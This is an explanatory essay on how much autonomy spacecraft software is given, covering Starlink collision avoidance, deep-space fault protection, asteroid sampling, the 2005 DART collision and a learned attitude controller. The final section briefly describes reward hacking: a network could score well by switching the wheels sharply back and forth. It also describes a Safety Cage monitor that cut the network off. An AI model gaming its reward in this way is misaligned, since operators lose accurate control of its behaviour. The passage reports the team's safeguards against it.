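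The software can freely revise any part of its plan that is more than 12 hours ahead. Within 12 hours, the plan is locked and only the collision-avoidance part of the software may change it. For satellites that are climbing or descending, the lock begins 3 hours ahead. A satellite in service typically makes a burn within about five hours of finalising the plan, and a climbing or descending satellite within about an hour. If a burn creates a new conjunction further ahead than the software had considered, as sometimes happens, the satellite makes another burn later.

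In the example above, suppose the CDM reaches the satellite 40 hours before closest approach. The software then has 28 hours before the lock, and may find one burn that both avoids the other object and keeps the satellite in its box. If a new CDM raises the Pc above the threshold six hours before closest approach, the avoidance software can still act despite the lock.

The weakness is that the satellite's data about other objects can be out of date. The Space Force screens every eight hours, so the satellite recalculates its own path about 48 times between screenings. Hejduk and colleagues consider this adequate for debris, whose path is mostly predictable, if the operator uses a cautious threshold. But a prediction for another working satellite can become wrong as soon as its operator fires an engine. SpaceX therefore agreed with NASA that Starlink satellites would make any avoidance manoeuvres,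 while NASA would publish its planned manoeuvres at least 24 hours ahead and keep to them.

Other operators face the same delay in learning what a Starlink satellite will do. A new trajectory that arrives just too late for one screening has to wait for the next. In *Automating Maneuvers*, Newman and Hejduk (2024) therefore ask for 16 hours' notice of an automated burn, which is longer than Starlink's 12-hour lock.

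### Faster tracking with Stargaze

SpaceX has since built its own source of tracking data. Every Starlink satellite carries star trackers, which also pick up passing satellites and debris. According to *Stargaze*, SpaceX's January 2026 announcement of the system, nearly 30,000 star trackers detect about 30 million passing objects a day. Software uses the sightings to calculate orbits, predict close approaches and issue CDMs within minutes. The announcement doesn't mention the ten-minute cycle or the 12-hour lock, so SpaceX may have changed either since 2023.

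In an example SpaceX gives from late 2025, a Starlink satellite was due to pass about 9,000 metres from another operator's satellite, which was manoeuvring without publishing its plans. Five hours before closest approach, the other satellite fired its engine and the predicted miss distance fell to about 60 metres. Stargaze detected the change and sent new CDMs, and the Starlink satellite responded within an hour of the detection. Breaking Defense's *SpaceX unveils ‘Stargaze’ space tracking system* (2026) reports a scare in December 2025 caused by an unannounced Chinese manoeuvre near a Starlink satellite. This may be the same event.

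This account comes from SpaceX, but its argument for faster tracking is convincing. With a screening every eight hours, there was a three-in-eight chance that none would occur in the five hours left. Even if one had, it would have helped only if radar had observed the other satellite after its burn.

SpaceX also suggests that the satellite might not have escaped if its reaction had required human approval. The example gives less support to this claim, because if the satellite reacted within an hour, about four hours remained, and someone on duty could have spent 20 minutes reviewing the burn. Workload is still the better argument against requiring human approval for each burn.

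SpaceX now shares the service with other operators. It had planned to start supplying Stargaze data to participating operators in spring 2026, but SatNews (2026) reports that the service opened to outside operators on 25 August. SpaceX's *Space Safety Platform Documentation* states that an operator who submits a trajectory usually gets screening results in less than a minute, and that the platform updates the positions of Starlink satellites every hour. The US government is also building a civil screening service, TraCSS. The Office of Space Commerce's *TraCSS Welcomes SpaceX as 10th Beta User* announced that TraCSS could already screen trajectories on demand.

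More sources make it less likely that one failure will leave a satellite without warnings. However, Stargaze detects a manoeuvre only after it has begun. SpaceX regards the other operator's published trajectory as the most definitive source, because only that operator knows what its satellite will do next.

### What SpaceX reported for the half-year to May 2026

The figure of 207,152 manoeuvres is SpaceX's own count, from a report it files under its US licences. According to the report, the object that Starlink satellites moved to avoid most often was a Chinese satellite called Tiantie, which accounted for 1,809 manoeuvres, about ten a day. The ten objects avoided most often accounted for only about 6.5 per cent of the total, so the manoeuvres were spread across many objects.

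The satellite-tracking site KeepTrack gives a count of 148,696 manoeuvres for the previous half-year, June to November 2025. The later figure is 39 per cent higher, but the risk of collision did not necessarily rise by the same amount. Part of the increase may come from a lower threshold for manoeuvring, which produces more manoeuvres even if nothing in orbit changes. SpaceX writes that it "now" uses "an even more conservative" threshold but does not say when it made the change.

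If objects cross the plane at random, the number that pass within a given distance is proportional to the square of that distance. In the earlier example, lowering the threshold from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10 million increases the distance from about 450 to 820 metres, which multiplies the number of manoeuvres by about 3.3. Lowering it to the same level from 1 in a million would add only about 17 per cent. Starlink also uses miss-distance rules that SpaceX does not specify, and its fleet changes from month to month. A fair comparison would count the conjunctions per satellite above the same fixed Pc in both periods.

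SpaceX also reported 22 cases in which a satellite did not reduce the risk as intended, or about one for every 9,400 manoeuvres. Its explanations fall into these categories.

| Cause given by SpaceX | First generation | Second generation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent radar tracking of the other object | 1 | 11 | 12 |
| Newly launched objects without adequate screening or predictions | 3 | 2 | 5 |
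| Inaccurate or missing predictions from the other satellite's operator | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Space-Track outage that delayed a CDM | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 6 | 16 | 22 |

In 19 of the 22 cases, SpaceX blames poor or late predictions of where the other object would be. The other three followed outages of Space-Track, the website through which the US military distributes CDMs. Five of the radar cases involved one object, RBSP A, which has an elongated orbit and long booms and is hard to track. The cases involving new launches arose because the screening required for a launch ends before the Space Force has catalogued the new objects and begun to screen them. That gap can last from a day to several weeks.

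SpaceX does not attribute any of these failures to its own avoidance software. This is plausible but hard for an outsider to check, because the company runs the software, classifies the failures and now also operates one of the tracking systems. The software can also fail by accepting data it should have rejected, so a bad prediction from outside does not fully explain a failed response. The count probably excludes close approaches that nobody detected. Stargaze was already in use in late 2025, so it did not prevent all of these failures.

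The same report lists four satellites with suspected hardware failures between 29 March and 14 June 2026. SpaceX had lost contact with two of them. The other two could no longer manoeuvre effectively, and avoidance rules only protect satellites that can move. SpaceX complains, reasonably, that it can't compare its record with the rest of the industry because few other operators have to report this information. For the same reason, these figures don't show whether Starlink's system works better than ground approval.

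### What people still decide

Newman and Hejduk argue that a satellite's autonomy depends on whether it uses information from outside its own constellation and whether people review and approve individual actions. Starlink's avoidance software relies heavily on outside information but starts burns without human approval of each one, although people make decisions before and around the burns.

People set the Pc threshold, the control boxes, the agreements on who gives way, the miss-distance rules and the length of the lock. They can also decide that some collisions matter more than others. NASA suggests that an operator with more conjunctions than it can handle could use a threshold ten times looser for those where a collision would produce little debris. Someone has to decide how much debris is acceptable before software can apply this rule.

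Engineers also decide when to release new software. After one of the recent hardware failures, SpaceX issued updates to reduce the chance of another. An update to the avoidance software could change thousands of later decisions, so an error in it could do far more damage than an analyst's mistake about one burn.

People do more of the planning when satellites must avoid crewed space stations. SpaceX's *Starlink Conjunction Avoidance with Crewed Space Stations* (2022) describes a keep-out zone around each of two stations, the International Space Station and China's Tiangong. The zone extends 5 kilometres above and below the station, 40 kilometres to each side, and 1,000 kilometres ahead and behind. SpaceX plans a satellite's climb several weeks ahead to avoid this zone. If the station changes course, the screening system alerts SpaceX's staff, who plan a new path. An unannounced burn that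 raises a station's orbit by only one kilometre can shift its position by more than 1,000 kilometres within a week. SpaceX says nothing can replace direct conversation between the operators when a satellite cannot manoeuvre or a station departs from its published path.

SpaceX's *Satellite Operators* lists a phone line for other companies that is staffed around the clock and an email address that pages the people on duty. These staff can coordinate the response to a conjunction, but that doesn't show they can stop a burn in time. NASA's handbook recommends that ground controllers be able to pause or abort any planned manoeuvre, whether software planned it on the ground or aboard the satellite. It also recommends a way to suspend automatic avoidance while another operator moves its satellite.

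### What the operator pays

In its filing SpaceX says the manoeuvres "carry considerable cost" but doesn't say how much propellant they use. A rough calculation suggests that a single early burn uses little. A small change of speed, Δv, along the direction of travel shifts a satellite along its orbit by about 3 × Δv × t after a time t of several hours. To move 1 kilometre, a satellite needs a change of about 0.8 centimetres a second if it has 12 hours, and about four times as much if it has only 3.

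If a second-generation Starlink satellite made 46 such manoeuvres a year, each 12 hours before the predicted close approach, and needed an equal burn to return to its box, its changes of speed over five years would total about 3.5 metres per second. That is 3 per cent of the roughly 110 metres per second needed to climb from 350 to 550 kilometres. Later or larger burns would raise that share. Propellant used for avoidance can't be used to hold the satellite's orbit, so frequent manoeuvres can shorten its working life.

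The timing of a burn therefore matters. NASA points out that most conjunctions turn out to be low-risk as tracking improves, so an operator that waits can often avoid moving the satellite at all. If the satellite still has to move, the burn will be larger and more disruptive than an earlier one would have been. In a ground-approved operation, the decision often depends on whether staff will be available later. Software is available at any hour, but the operator still has to choose how many unnecessary early burns it will accept to avoid a few large late ones.

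When a satellite has to avoid a collision, the lost service time can matter more than the propellant it uses. SpaceX's 2022 memo gives figures for a satellite that can't begin its climb at the best time because it has to avoid a space station. If it leaves a day early and waits at 420 kilometres for its orbit to line up, it reaches its service position about 14 hours late. If it leaves a day late, it may have to go above its target orbit and wait there, which delays it by about 22 days and uses around 10 per cent of the propellant needed for the climb. It can't serve customers until it arrives. These figures are for re-planned climbs, and an ordinary avoidance burn by a satellite already in service would normally be much less disruptive.

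SpaceX also retires some satellites early to keep its fleet manoeuvrable. It removes satellites from orbit when long-term forecasts suggest they may become unreliable, and accepts that many of them would never have failed. The company loses working satellites as a result, while every operator in nearby orbits has fewer dead satellites to avoid.

### The European Space Agency's proposal

On 2 September 2019, ESA raised the orbit of its Earth-science satellite Aeolus to avoid a Starlink satellite. The Space Review's *Keeping satellites from going bump in the night* reports that this was the first time ESA had moved a spacecraft to avoid part of a "megaconstellation". ESA's Holger Krag said afterwards that without traffic rules and communication protocols, avoiding collisions depended on the operators' "pragmatism".

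That December, Krag and four co-authors presented a proposal called CREAM (Collision Risk Estimation and Automated Mitigation). *Collision avoidance*, a page from the German Aerospace Center, lists their paper among its references. The proposal's name describes the same two tasks that Starlink's software performs, estimating the risk and then acting on it. But as a proposal, CREAM has no record of manoeuvres or failures to compare with Starlink's.

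ESA also has a different reason to automate, which is to save its analysts some time. Its fleet is far smaller than Starlink's, and a few analysts can review every serious conjunction at the common threshold. After the Aeolus manoeuvre, Krag described the difficulty as a lack of agreed rules between operators, which automation would not have resolved.

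## What may a distant spacecraft decide before Earth can answer?

SpaceX could in principle pay people to approve every Starlink manoeuvre. NASA could not do this for a probe passing Pluto, because a question and its answer take nine hours to travel. The operator of a distant spacecraft has to decide in advance how the spacecraft will respond to a failure, when it will abandon an approach to a surface, and sometimes how it will choose its next task.

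### Stopping when something fails

A deep-space probe can't count on prompt help. It may transmit between its scheduled contacts but has no assurance that anyone is receiving, as Pell, Sawyer and colleagues point out in *Mission Operations with an Autonomous Agent*, a paper written shortly before NASA launched the test probe Deep Space 1 in 1998. Until the next contact, the probe depends on its fault protection.

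Fault protection software detects a reading outside its expected range, then runs further checks to isolate the unit responsible. It then attempts a repair, for example by resetting the unit or switching to a backup. If the repair fails, or the software can't identify the cause, the spacecraft cancels its current command sequence and enters safe mode. Pell and colleagues note that the mission then loses whatever the cancelled sequence would have done.

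Before launch, people approve the limits that signal a fault when crossed and the spacecraft's response to each fault. The spacecraft can still stop for a false alarm, as SOHO did, or respond using a bad setting, as Hitomi did.

Fault protection worked well on New Horizons, NASA's Pluto probe. On 4 July 2015, ten days before the flyby, its main computer overloaded while compressing old science data and storing a large set of commands for the flyby. Fault protection switched to the backup computer and put the spacecraft into safe mode, and controllers lost contact for about 80 minutes. People on the ground had scheduled both jobs, so the software protected the spacecraft from a plan they had approved.

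The controllers restored normal science operations on 7 July. Signals took nine hours to make the round trip, so the controllers could fit at most eight exchanges with the spacecraft into those three days. The mission lost about 30 observations, none of which it needed for its main goals, and NASA and the scientists bore the loss.

### When stopping is the greater danger

The same response during the flyby would have been disastrous. New Horizons passed Pluto at about 14 kilometres a second, with a closest approach of about 12,500 kilometres. In the nine hours needed for a call for help to reach Earth and a reply to return, the spacecraft would have travelled some 450,000 kilometres and missed its best views of Pluto, with no way to turn back.

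Suppose that safe mode itself is safe. Let p be the chance that carrying on after a fault destroys the spacecraft, C the value of everything that would be lost with it, and S the value of what would be lost by stopping. Carrying on is then the better choice when

p × C < S

On an ordinary day, stopping loses only a few observations (S), so even a small probability of losing the spacecraft by continuing (p) justifies stopping. A probe entering orbit must brake in time or it will fly past the planet and lose most of its mission. S is then almost as large as the loss of the spacecraft (C), so the operator should accept nearly any p. A flyby falls between these cases, and C rises as the spacecraft records data that it has not yet sent home. New Horizons transmitted a selection of images just before its closest approach in case it did not survive.

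For the flyby, the team put New Horizons into "encounter mode". If a fault occurred, the software would try to fix it and rejoin the planned timeline without waiting for Earth. Engineers included the change of mode in the flyby commands, and the mission's managers approved it with the rest of the plan, so the software did not make the comparison above.

Cassini's developers built a similar arrangement for the spacecraft's arrival at Saturn. Pell and colleagues explain that if the main engine shut down during the braking burn, the flight software would switch to the backup engine and restart the same sequence. It would also recalculate the burn to account for the speed the spacecraft had already lost and its new position. The developers designed all this for one event on one spacecraft, and the software could not write a different sequence.

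An approved rule to keep going can still do harm if the software misdiagnoses the fault and continues on damaged equipment. Nobody can step in before the event is over. The agency that chose the rule would then lose the spacecraft, and the scientists would lose their data.

An operator can also choose to fly for a time without full fault protection. ESA did this successfully with Hera, a probe now studying the asteroid Didymos and its small moon Dimorphos, which NASA's DART spacecraft deliberately struck in 2022. ESA's *Cruise control* (2026) explains that Hera launched in October 2024 before it could fully detect, isolate and recover from faults. A later launch would have meant waiting two years for the next chance to swing past Mars, and a much longer journey. Until the team finished the software, the spacecraft might not have recovered from an onboard error by itself. The team watched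 it carefully but typically had only two eight-hour contacts a week during the cruise phase, so a fault just after one of them could have gone unnoticed for days.

### Touching an asteroid

When NASA's OSIRIS-REx touched the asteroid Bennu on 20 October 2020, the signal took 18.5 minutes to reach Earth. The spacecraft was to touch the surface for a few seconds, collect a sample and leave. The mission team gave the final go-ahead before the spacecraft left its orbit, more than four hours before contact, and the onboard software controlled it from then on.

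The software compared camera images with a stored catalogue of surface features to work out the spacecraft's position and speed. It used these to adjust the last burns and predict where the sampling arm would touch. It then checked that point against a hazard map that the team had prepared and loaded. If the point lay in an area marked unsafe, the spacecraft would fire its thrusters and back away at a height of about 5 metres. At its descent speed of about 10 centimetres a second, it would reach that height about 50 seconds before contact, while an answer from Earth would have taken 37 minutes.

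The team could make the map cautious because an unnecessary retreat would have used only time and some propellant, while landing on a boulder could have destroyed the spacecraft. The spacecraft carried enough nitrogen to stir up the sample on three attempts, so it could try again after a retreat.

OSIRIS-REx touched down within a metre of its target, and the hazard check passed. But the surface offered almost no resistance, and the arm sank about half a metre before the thrusters pushed the spacecraft away. The map showed where the ground was rough but not how firm it was. The order to leave within seconds, which people had also approved beforehand, protected the spacecraft from a danger that the abort rule did not cover.

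Stones then jammed the lid of the sample container open, and material began to escape. The team on Earth had time to handle this problem and decided to stow the sample early. NASA lost some material, but the spacecraft still brought home about 120 grams, twice the mission's requirement.

Controllers of Japan's Hayabusa2, which touched the asteroid Ryugu twice in 2019, stayed involved for longer. During most of the descent, they compared the spacecraft's images with a model of the asteroid and sent corrections. They gave final permission when it was still hundreds of metres up. For the last part of the first landing, the spacecraft tracked a reflective marker it had dropped on the surface months before and used a laser to measure its height.

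Hayabusa2's abort rules stopped a rehearsal descent in September 2018, when the laser altimeter could not get reliable readings from Ryugu's very dark surface at about 600 metres. JAXA also postponed the first landing from October to the following February because the surface had far more boulders than expected. Neither delay endangered the spacecraft. Before the second landing, JAXA had to decide whether to risk the sample already on board for the chance of another. An onboard rule could have settled this only if people had first decided how much each sample was worth.

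### Hera at Didymos

Hera reached its target in the autumn of 2026 and began surveying it from 25 to 30 kilometres away. TecnoAndroid's *Sonda Hera vola a rettangoli attorno agli asteroidi di DART* puts the spacecraft 196.5 million kilometres from Earth, so a signal takes about 11 minutes each way. The target's gravity is too weak for an ordinary close orbit, so Hera drifts in nearly straight lines at about 12 centimetres a second and fires its thrusters every three or four days to turn 90 degrees, tracing a rough rectangle.

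People still do much of the work. ESA's *Finding Hera's way* (2026) describes six teams that examine incoming data and make independent checks. Preparing one set of commands may take ten hours. Hera's path also gives some protection. ESA's *Hera operations* explains that a failed burn leaves the spacecraft drifting away from the asteroids. Neither the software nor the controllers therefore need to react quickly.

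This changes as Hera moves closer to the asteroid. ESA's *Virtual flying lessons for Hera asteroid mission* says that the low speeds make accurate burns essential near the surface, where a small error could lead to a collision. ESA has therefore given the onboard software authority to correct the path, estimate the risk of collision and carry out a manoeuvre to avoid one. The table below shows how the navigation method changes with distance, and adds how long Hera would take to reach the surface if it headed straight there at 12 centimetres a second.

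| Distance | Time to impact | How the software finds its way |
|---|---|---|
| 25 km | 58 hours | Compares the outline of Didymos with a sphere |
| 10 km | 23 hours | Changes to the average position of the sunlit pixels |
| 2 km | 4.6 hours | Changes to tracking boulders and craters from image to image |
| 1 km | 2.3 hours | Continues to track surface features |

The 22-minute round trip is a small part of the delay. The ground may need ten hours to prepare commands, and Hera can travel more than 4 kilometres in that time. Controllers have contact for about eight hours a day, so they may also have to wait up to 16 hours to send the commands. In an emergency they could presumably prepare a simple retreat faster, but if Hera were 1 kilometre from the asteroid, they couldn't rely on having contact in time.

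ESA spent more than a year and a half testing this software, including 50 days with the ground systems, and uploaded it in July 2026. Before launch, ESA had less time to test surface-feature tracking, the method for the closest approaches. ESA's *Hera asteroid mission tested self-driving technique at Mars* (2025) reports that the software locked onto dozens of craters and other features as Hera flew past the planet. The flyby was a good test of the tracking, although Mars is a much easier target than a small asteroid whose shape was uncertain.

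According to RMF24's *Skutki kosmicznej kolizji zachwyciły naukowców*, the first results from Didymos show that Dimorphos is now tumbling chaotically and that hundreds of boulders a few metres across surround the two asteroids. Hera will have to avoid these boulders as it moves closer, first to 13 kilometres in December. ESA expected debris from the DART impact, but it approved the software before seeing these boulders, and a collision check designed around two asteroids may be less useful against small loose rocks.

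It is unclear how much Hera already decides for itself. The original plan was to fly it manually from the ground until it released its two small companion satellites, which ESA intends for January 2027. GMV, the Spanish company that built the guidance system, announced in November that ESA had brought fully autonomous operations forward by several months. Infobae's *Un sistema español guía la primera misión de protección planetaria de Europa* (2026) adds that ESA made the change after the system had performed well on the journey. The claim is plausible, but it comes from a company with an interest in the system's reputation. Infobae describes Hera as carrying out planned manoeuvres without waiting for orders, which is still pre-authorised autonomy.

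### Writing its own plan

Fault protection and an abort rule both select from a short list of actions that people have written. In 1999 NASA tested Remote Agent, software that could write its own list, on Deep Space 1. It received goals, such as taking pictures of a target, and worked out the commands to achieve them.

Pell and colleagues describe three components. A planner turned goals into a schedule that respected limits on resources and the order of events. For example, the camera could take a picture only while the spacecraft was pointing at the target. An executive turned each activity into detailed commands and ran the activities in parallel. A diagnosis component compared what the hardware was doing with a model of how it should behave, inferred what had failed and suggested repairs. If a plan could not continue, the executive put the spacecraft into a stable standby state and requested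 a new plan from the planner.

The first prototype, in 1995, had no real provision for people on the ground. It managed a simulated arrival at Saturn by itself and recovered from a wide variety of failures, including some unintended errors in the simulator. When the developers began working with the people who would operate a real mission, they had to let controllers give the system anything from a broad goal to an exactly timed command, tell it that a sensor was faulty, and choose how much of its reasoning to see.

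NASA limited Remote Agent's flight to a short experiment in May 1999. The team approved the goals, models and simulated faults in advance, kept the spacecraft's ordinary fault protection running, and could end the experiment by command. Remote Agent took control on 17 May, produced a plan and began to carry it out. The next day, controllers noticed that it had not switched off the ion engine on time.

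The cause was a deadlock in the executive. Two of its parallel processes were each waiting for the other, so neither could continue. The fault depended on rare timing that ground tests had not produced. Before the flight, NASA researchers had found the same kind of error in another part of Remote Agent, using a program that explores many possible orders of events.

The ground team collected the data it needed, stopped the experiment and found the cause within hours. It wrote a fix but decided not to install it, because the deadlock was unlikely to recur and a hurried software change was also risky. On 21 May the team ran a shorter scenario to cover the remaining objectives. Remote Agent handled simulated failures of an electronics unit, a sensor and a thruster, and NASA counted all the experiment's objectives as met.

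NASA lost some experiment time, but the spacecraft was unharmed. The deadlock would have stopped Remote Agent from finishing even if every plan it made had been sound. The team recovered easily because it could still contact the spacecraft and turn the software off. On a probe out of contact at a critical moment, the same error could have ended the mission.

### Rovers and newer planners

Mars rovers have gradually taken on parts of this work. People still choose where a rover should go, and in December 2025 they also tested driving plans written by an AI model. The rover's software then uses camera images to map the ground ahead and pick a path round obstacles. Perseverance used this software for 88 per cent of the 17.7 kilometres it drove in its first Martian year. Curiosity and Perseverance also use target-selection software called AEGIS. Scientists describe the kind of rock that interests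 them, and AEGIS finds matching rocks in an image and points an instrument at the best one.

People approve the destination, the areas to avoid, the limits on tilt and the description of a good target. Within those limits a rover can still choose an uninteresting rock, which wastes a little time, or drive into soft sand. Cameras detect rocks and slopes well but are poor at showing how firm the ground is. The map of Bennu had the same weakness. The rover Spirit broke through a thin crust in 2009 and never got free, which can happen whether a person or the rover chooses the path.

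Two recent additions to Mars rovers' autonomy are modest, and neither lets a rover choose its own purpose. In 2025 JPL described software that lets Curiosity go to sleep early when it finishes its tasks ahead of schedule, which recovers some of the time and power that cautious planning wastes. In February 2026 JPL reported that Perseverance could find its own position by matching its panoramas to maps made from orbit, which lets it drive further before people have to work out where it is.

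Onboard planning software in the outer solar system would have more freedom. In Castano and colleagues' imagined Neptune tour, the spacecraft detects a plume rising from Triton while mapping the moon's surface. It interrupts the mapping to observe the plume, then re-plans the rest to lose as little coverage as possible. In another scenario, the camera resets and an observation overruns, so the software drops less important targets to keep one that the spacecraft will have no other chance to observe.

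In the proposed workflow, scientists could submit and rank more requests than the spacecraft can carry out, and the software would work down the list as conditions allowed. The ranking would therefore become one of the most important things people approve. It can reflect only what they know when they write it, so the software could follow it exactly and still miss something new that nobody had thought to rank. The scientists might not find out, because the spacecraft may keep no data on what it passed over.

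### Why the owner carries most of the risk

A failure in deep space seldom harms anyone outside the mission, because other operators' spacecraft are rarely nearby and there are no people below. The agency loses its spacecraft, the governments that paid for it lose their money, and scientists may lose years of work. Germany contributed about 130 million euros to Hera, or 37 per cent of the funding, according to *ESA's Hera spacecraft captures images of asteroid impact crater* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026). That implies a total of about 350 million euros at stake.

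Broad delegation is easier to justify because the agency that approves the hazard map or the keep-going rule will also suffer if either is wrong. It therefore has good reason to be careful, and it can reasonably take a risk with its own property that it should not impose on a stranger. The taxpayers who fund the exploration mission never see the rule, but they know the mission might fail.

The argument for letting a spacecraft act without approval weakens when others are close by. Hera's companion satellites have their own operators in Italy and Luxembourg, and ESA (2025) calls the risk of a collision among the three spacecraft, or with an asteroid, real. Those operators are partners who have helped to plan the manoeuvres and accepted the danger. People on Earth have done neither when a spacecraft returns. In September 2023, the OSIRIS-REx team again had to give approval before the spacecraft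 released its sample capsule towards the Utah desert.

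## What would unconstrained autonomy be, and how near has any spacecraft come to it?

An operator could give up command authority over a spacecraft by setting no binding limits on what it does, keeping no effective override, or letting the software choose its own goals. Fully unconstrained autonomy would combine all three. A spacecraft that its builders call fully autonomous may meet only one of these conditions, so it helps to check each separately.

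A limit is binding if it holds even when the software is wrong. For example, a cap on engine time is binding if a separate circuit enforces it. A rule to stay 100 metres from another satellite is weaker if the software applies it using its own estimate of the distance, because a bad estimate can let the spacecraft get too close even though the rule is still in place.

An override works if somebody notices the problem, a command can reach the spacecraft in time, and the spacecraft will obey it. Most spacecraft lose this protection between contact windows, and a spacecraft with no command receiver never has it.

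It is harder to judge whether humans choose the goals. A person can state a goal directly, such as a direction to point in, or write a scoring rule and let software find whatever scores best. Both are human choices, although a scoring rule leaves more room for surprises. This constraint would be missing if the software adopted purposes that nobody had set or rewrote its own scoring rule.

The test applies to consequential decisions, so software that freely controls a camera but has no control over the engine is far from unconstrained autonomy. A dead satellite is also far from it because it makes no decisions, even though nobody can command it.

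### The DART collision of 2005

On 15 April 2005 NASA launched the Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology (DART) to find and approach a satellite called MUBLCOM without help from the ground. According to FlightGlobal, NASA wanted the spacecraft to come within about 5 metres of MUBLCOM and hold its position. The Double Asteroid Redirection Test, whose spacecraft struck the asteroid moon Dimorphos in 2022, is a different mission with the same acronym.

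DART's designers gave it no means of receiving commands. NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results* describes this choice as "philosophically consistent" with a demonstration of autonomy. The first eight hours went to plan, although ground staff noticed an irregularity in the navigation. DART reached an orbit about 40 kilometres behind MUBLCOM and 7.5 kilometres below it. When it began its approach, the staff saw that it was using far more propellant than expected. They realised that the mission would probably end early, but they could not intervene.

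The fault lay in how DART worked out its position. Its software kept a running estimate of position and speed and compared it with measurements from its sensors. When the two differed too much, the software discarded the estimate and started again from the main GPS receiver's measurements. But the receiver's velocity reading was wrong by about 0.6 metres a second. If uncorrected, that error shifts a calculated position by about 108 metres in three minutes. So each new estimate drifted away from the measurements until the software reset it again, roughly every three minutes throughout the mission. The thrusters kept firing in response to the bad data, which used up the propellant.

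For the final approach, DART had a second sensor, which bounced laser light off targets on MUBLCOM. At first this sensor gave only MUBLCOM's direction. It would start measuring distance only after DART flew through an imaginary sphere, 6.3 metres in radius, 200 metres behind the satellite. DART missed the sphere by less than 2 metres. From then on it could aim at MUBLCOM more and more accurately without knowing how far away it was.

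Collision-avoidance software activated 1 minute 23 seconds before the impact, but it relied on the same navigation data. When the two spacecraft hit, DART was moving towards MUBLCOM at 1.5 metres a second, but its software calculated that it was 130 metres away and retreating. Nearly four minutes later, DART began its planned departure because it calculated that its propellant was almost gone, although about 30 per cent remained.

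MUBLCOM survived and returned to service after an automatic reset. FlightGlobal reported that the impact had changed its orbit by 5.5 to 9.5 kilometres. DART, which cost NASA $110 million, met none of its 14 objectives for close-range work.

The chief investigator, Scott Croomes, told reporters that there was "not one single cause" (SpaceNews, 2006). The mission team had never installed a software fix for the receiver's known velocity error, because most of its members believed that nothing used that reading. The simulator modelled the reading as perfect, so tests on it could not reveal the problem. Late in development, the team also changed a setting that controlled how much the software relied on its own estimate instead of the measurements. The new value gave the estimate too much weight, and the team did not test the change properly because it was under pressure to keep the launch date.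 The investigation board later showed that the old value would have ended the cycle of resets.

The board also attributed the failure to how NASA and its contractor, Orbital Sciences Corporation, had run the project. An inexperienced design team had rejected expert advice. The failure analysis had considered what would happen if a navigation unit stopped working, but not if it worked badly. NASA had bought the mission as a cheap, risky experiment and left most design decisions to the contractor, although NASA headquarters disputed that this type of contract was a cause. The board recommended that future spacecraft of this kind have a collision sensor completely independent of their main navigation sensors.

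The public summary does not list the missing command link among the root causes, and NASA has not released the full report. The omission is understandable, since a properly tested DART might not have needed rescuing. But the staff had noticed the navigation trouble within the first eight hours, and the collision came shortly before hour eleven. With a command link and enough contact time, they would have had about three hours to stop the approach. They would have been less likely to prevent the collision in the last minutes, since nobody knew at the time that it had happened.

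DART was still well short of unconstrained autonomy. People had chosen its target and objectives, and its software was mainly a timed list of fixed commands, an approach carried over from a rocket. Its autonomy was pre-authorised, with no override, and its main protection against a collision failed along with its navigation.

### Qimingxing-1 and the claim of full control

In 2023 the South China Morning Post's *China scientists carry out ‘rule-breaking’ AI experiment in space* reported that researchers at Wuhan University had given an AI full control of a small Earth-observation satellite, Qimingxing-1, for 24 hours. The AI selected places on Earth, including Patna in India and Osaka in Japan, and ordered the satellite to look at them. The newspaper pointed out that Patna is home to an Indian regiment that had fought Chinese troops in 2020, and that US Navy ships sometimes visit Osaka. Nobody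 explained why the AI had picked either city.

The AI ran on the ground and planned the day's observations, allowing for cloud, camera angles, the value of each target and the limits on how the satellite could move. The article does not describe it firing an engine, changing the orbit or switching off any of the satellite's protections. "Full control" seems to have meant control of what the satellite photographed. Software aboard NASA's Earth Observing-1 was changing that satellite's observation plan nearly two decades earlier.

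The research paper makes a more modest claim. In *Semantic Description Driven Autonomous Mission Planning Method for QMX-1*, Wu, Wang and Chen (2023) wanted to use the time that the satellite wasted when nobody had requested images. They built a worldwide database of possible targets and a planning model that chose the most valuable ones, then tested the method using the satellite. Their abstract mentions neither 24 hours nor full control. According to the newspaper, the researchers said the approach "breaks the existing rules in mission planning". This appears to refer to the practice of waiting for a request, which is not a safety limit.

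The claim of full control therefore rests on one newspaper's reading of one paper. An unnamed scientist in Shanghai who was not involved in the work told the South China Morning Post that he believed human operators would cut the AI off immediately if it misbehaved. This is plausible, because a ground-based AI can reach a satellite only through a ground station, but he was not describing how the team had set up the experiment. MITRE's *Wuhan University rule-breaking with AI-controlled satellite experiments* quotes Charles Clancy, an executive at the US research organisation, as saying that every major company already operates its satellites with some automation. Qimingxing-1 was also a modest spacecraft, which Wuhan University describes as a teaching project that more than fifty students helped to design, build and test.

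The AI picked Patna, but people had built the database it chose from and the model that ranked the targets. The newspaper adds that the AI had learned from an enormous library of text, which would make its rankings harder to predict. Even so, it would still be pursuing a goal that the researchers had set.

### Neural networks that steer satellites

Engineers can read DART's rules in its code, which is how the board found the faulty reset. A learned controller is harder to inspect because its behaviour comes from training. On 30 October 2025, such a controller turned InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite, to a commanded orientation. The University of Würzburg's *World Premiere in Space* (2025) announced the test as a world first.

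In *LeLaR*, Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) describe how they trained the controller, a small neural network, by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions in a simulator and receives a numerical reward for good results. Once a second, the network takes in the satellite's orientation error, its rotation and the speeds of its three reaction wheels, and produces a torque command for each wheel. On its first run in orbit, it brought the satellite within one degree of the target orientation in 114 seconds.

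The team had trained this first version without a limit on rotation speed. The flight's safety limits included a maximum of 20 degrees a second, which the network might have exceeded on a large turn, so the team retrained it with a penalty for rotating faster than 10 degrees a second. They also penalised abrupt changes of torque, because the network might otherwise have scored well by switching the wheels sharply back and forth. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means satisfying a scoring rule in a way its authors did not want.

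A separate program called the Safety Cage protected the satellite regardless of what the network had learned. It compared telemetry with limits on wheel speed and rotation. If a value went too high, the program would switch the network off and leave the satellite idle until an operator reset it. InnoCube could tumble safely in that state because its solar panels would still collect enough power. The team ran the first tests live, during passes of up to 12 minutes, and later limited unsupervised tests to 15 minutes.

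The wheels behaved worse in orbit than in the simulator. They sometimes took up to 20 seconds to respond after starting, and at low speeds they could fail to respond to commands for several seconds. In seven turns on 17 December, the network still settled on the target in 44 to 96 seconds. This is good evidence that a learned controller can tolerate moderate differences between simulation and orbit. It doesn't show how accurately the satellite could point at a star, because the team measured its orientation only relative to a starting position.

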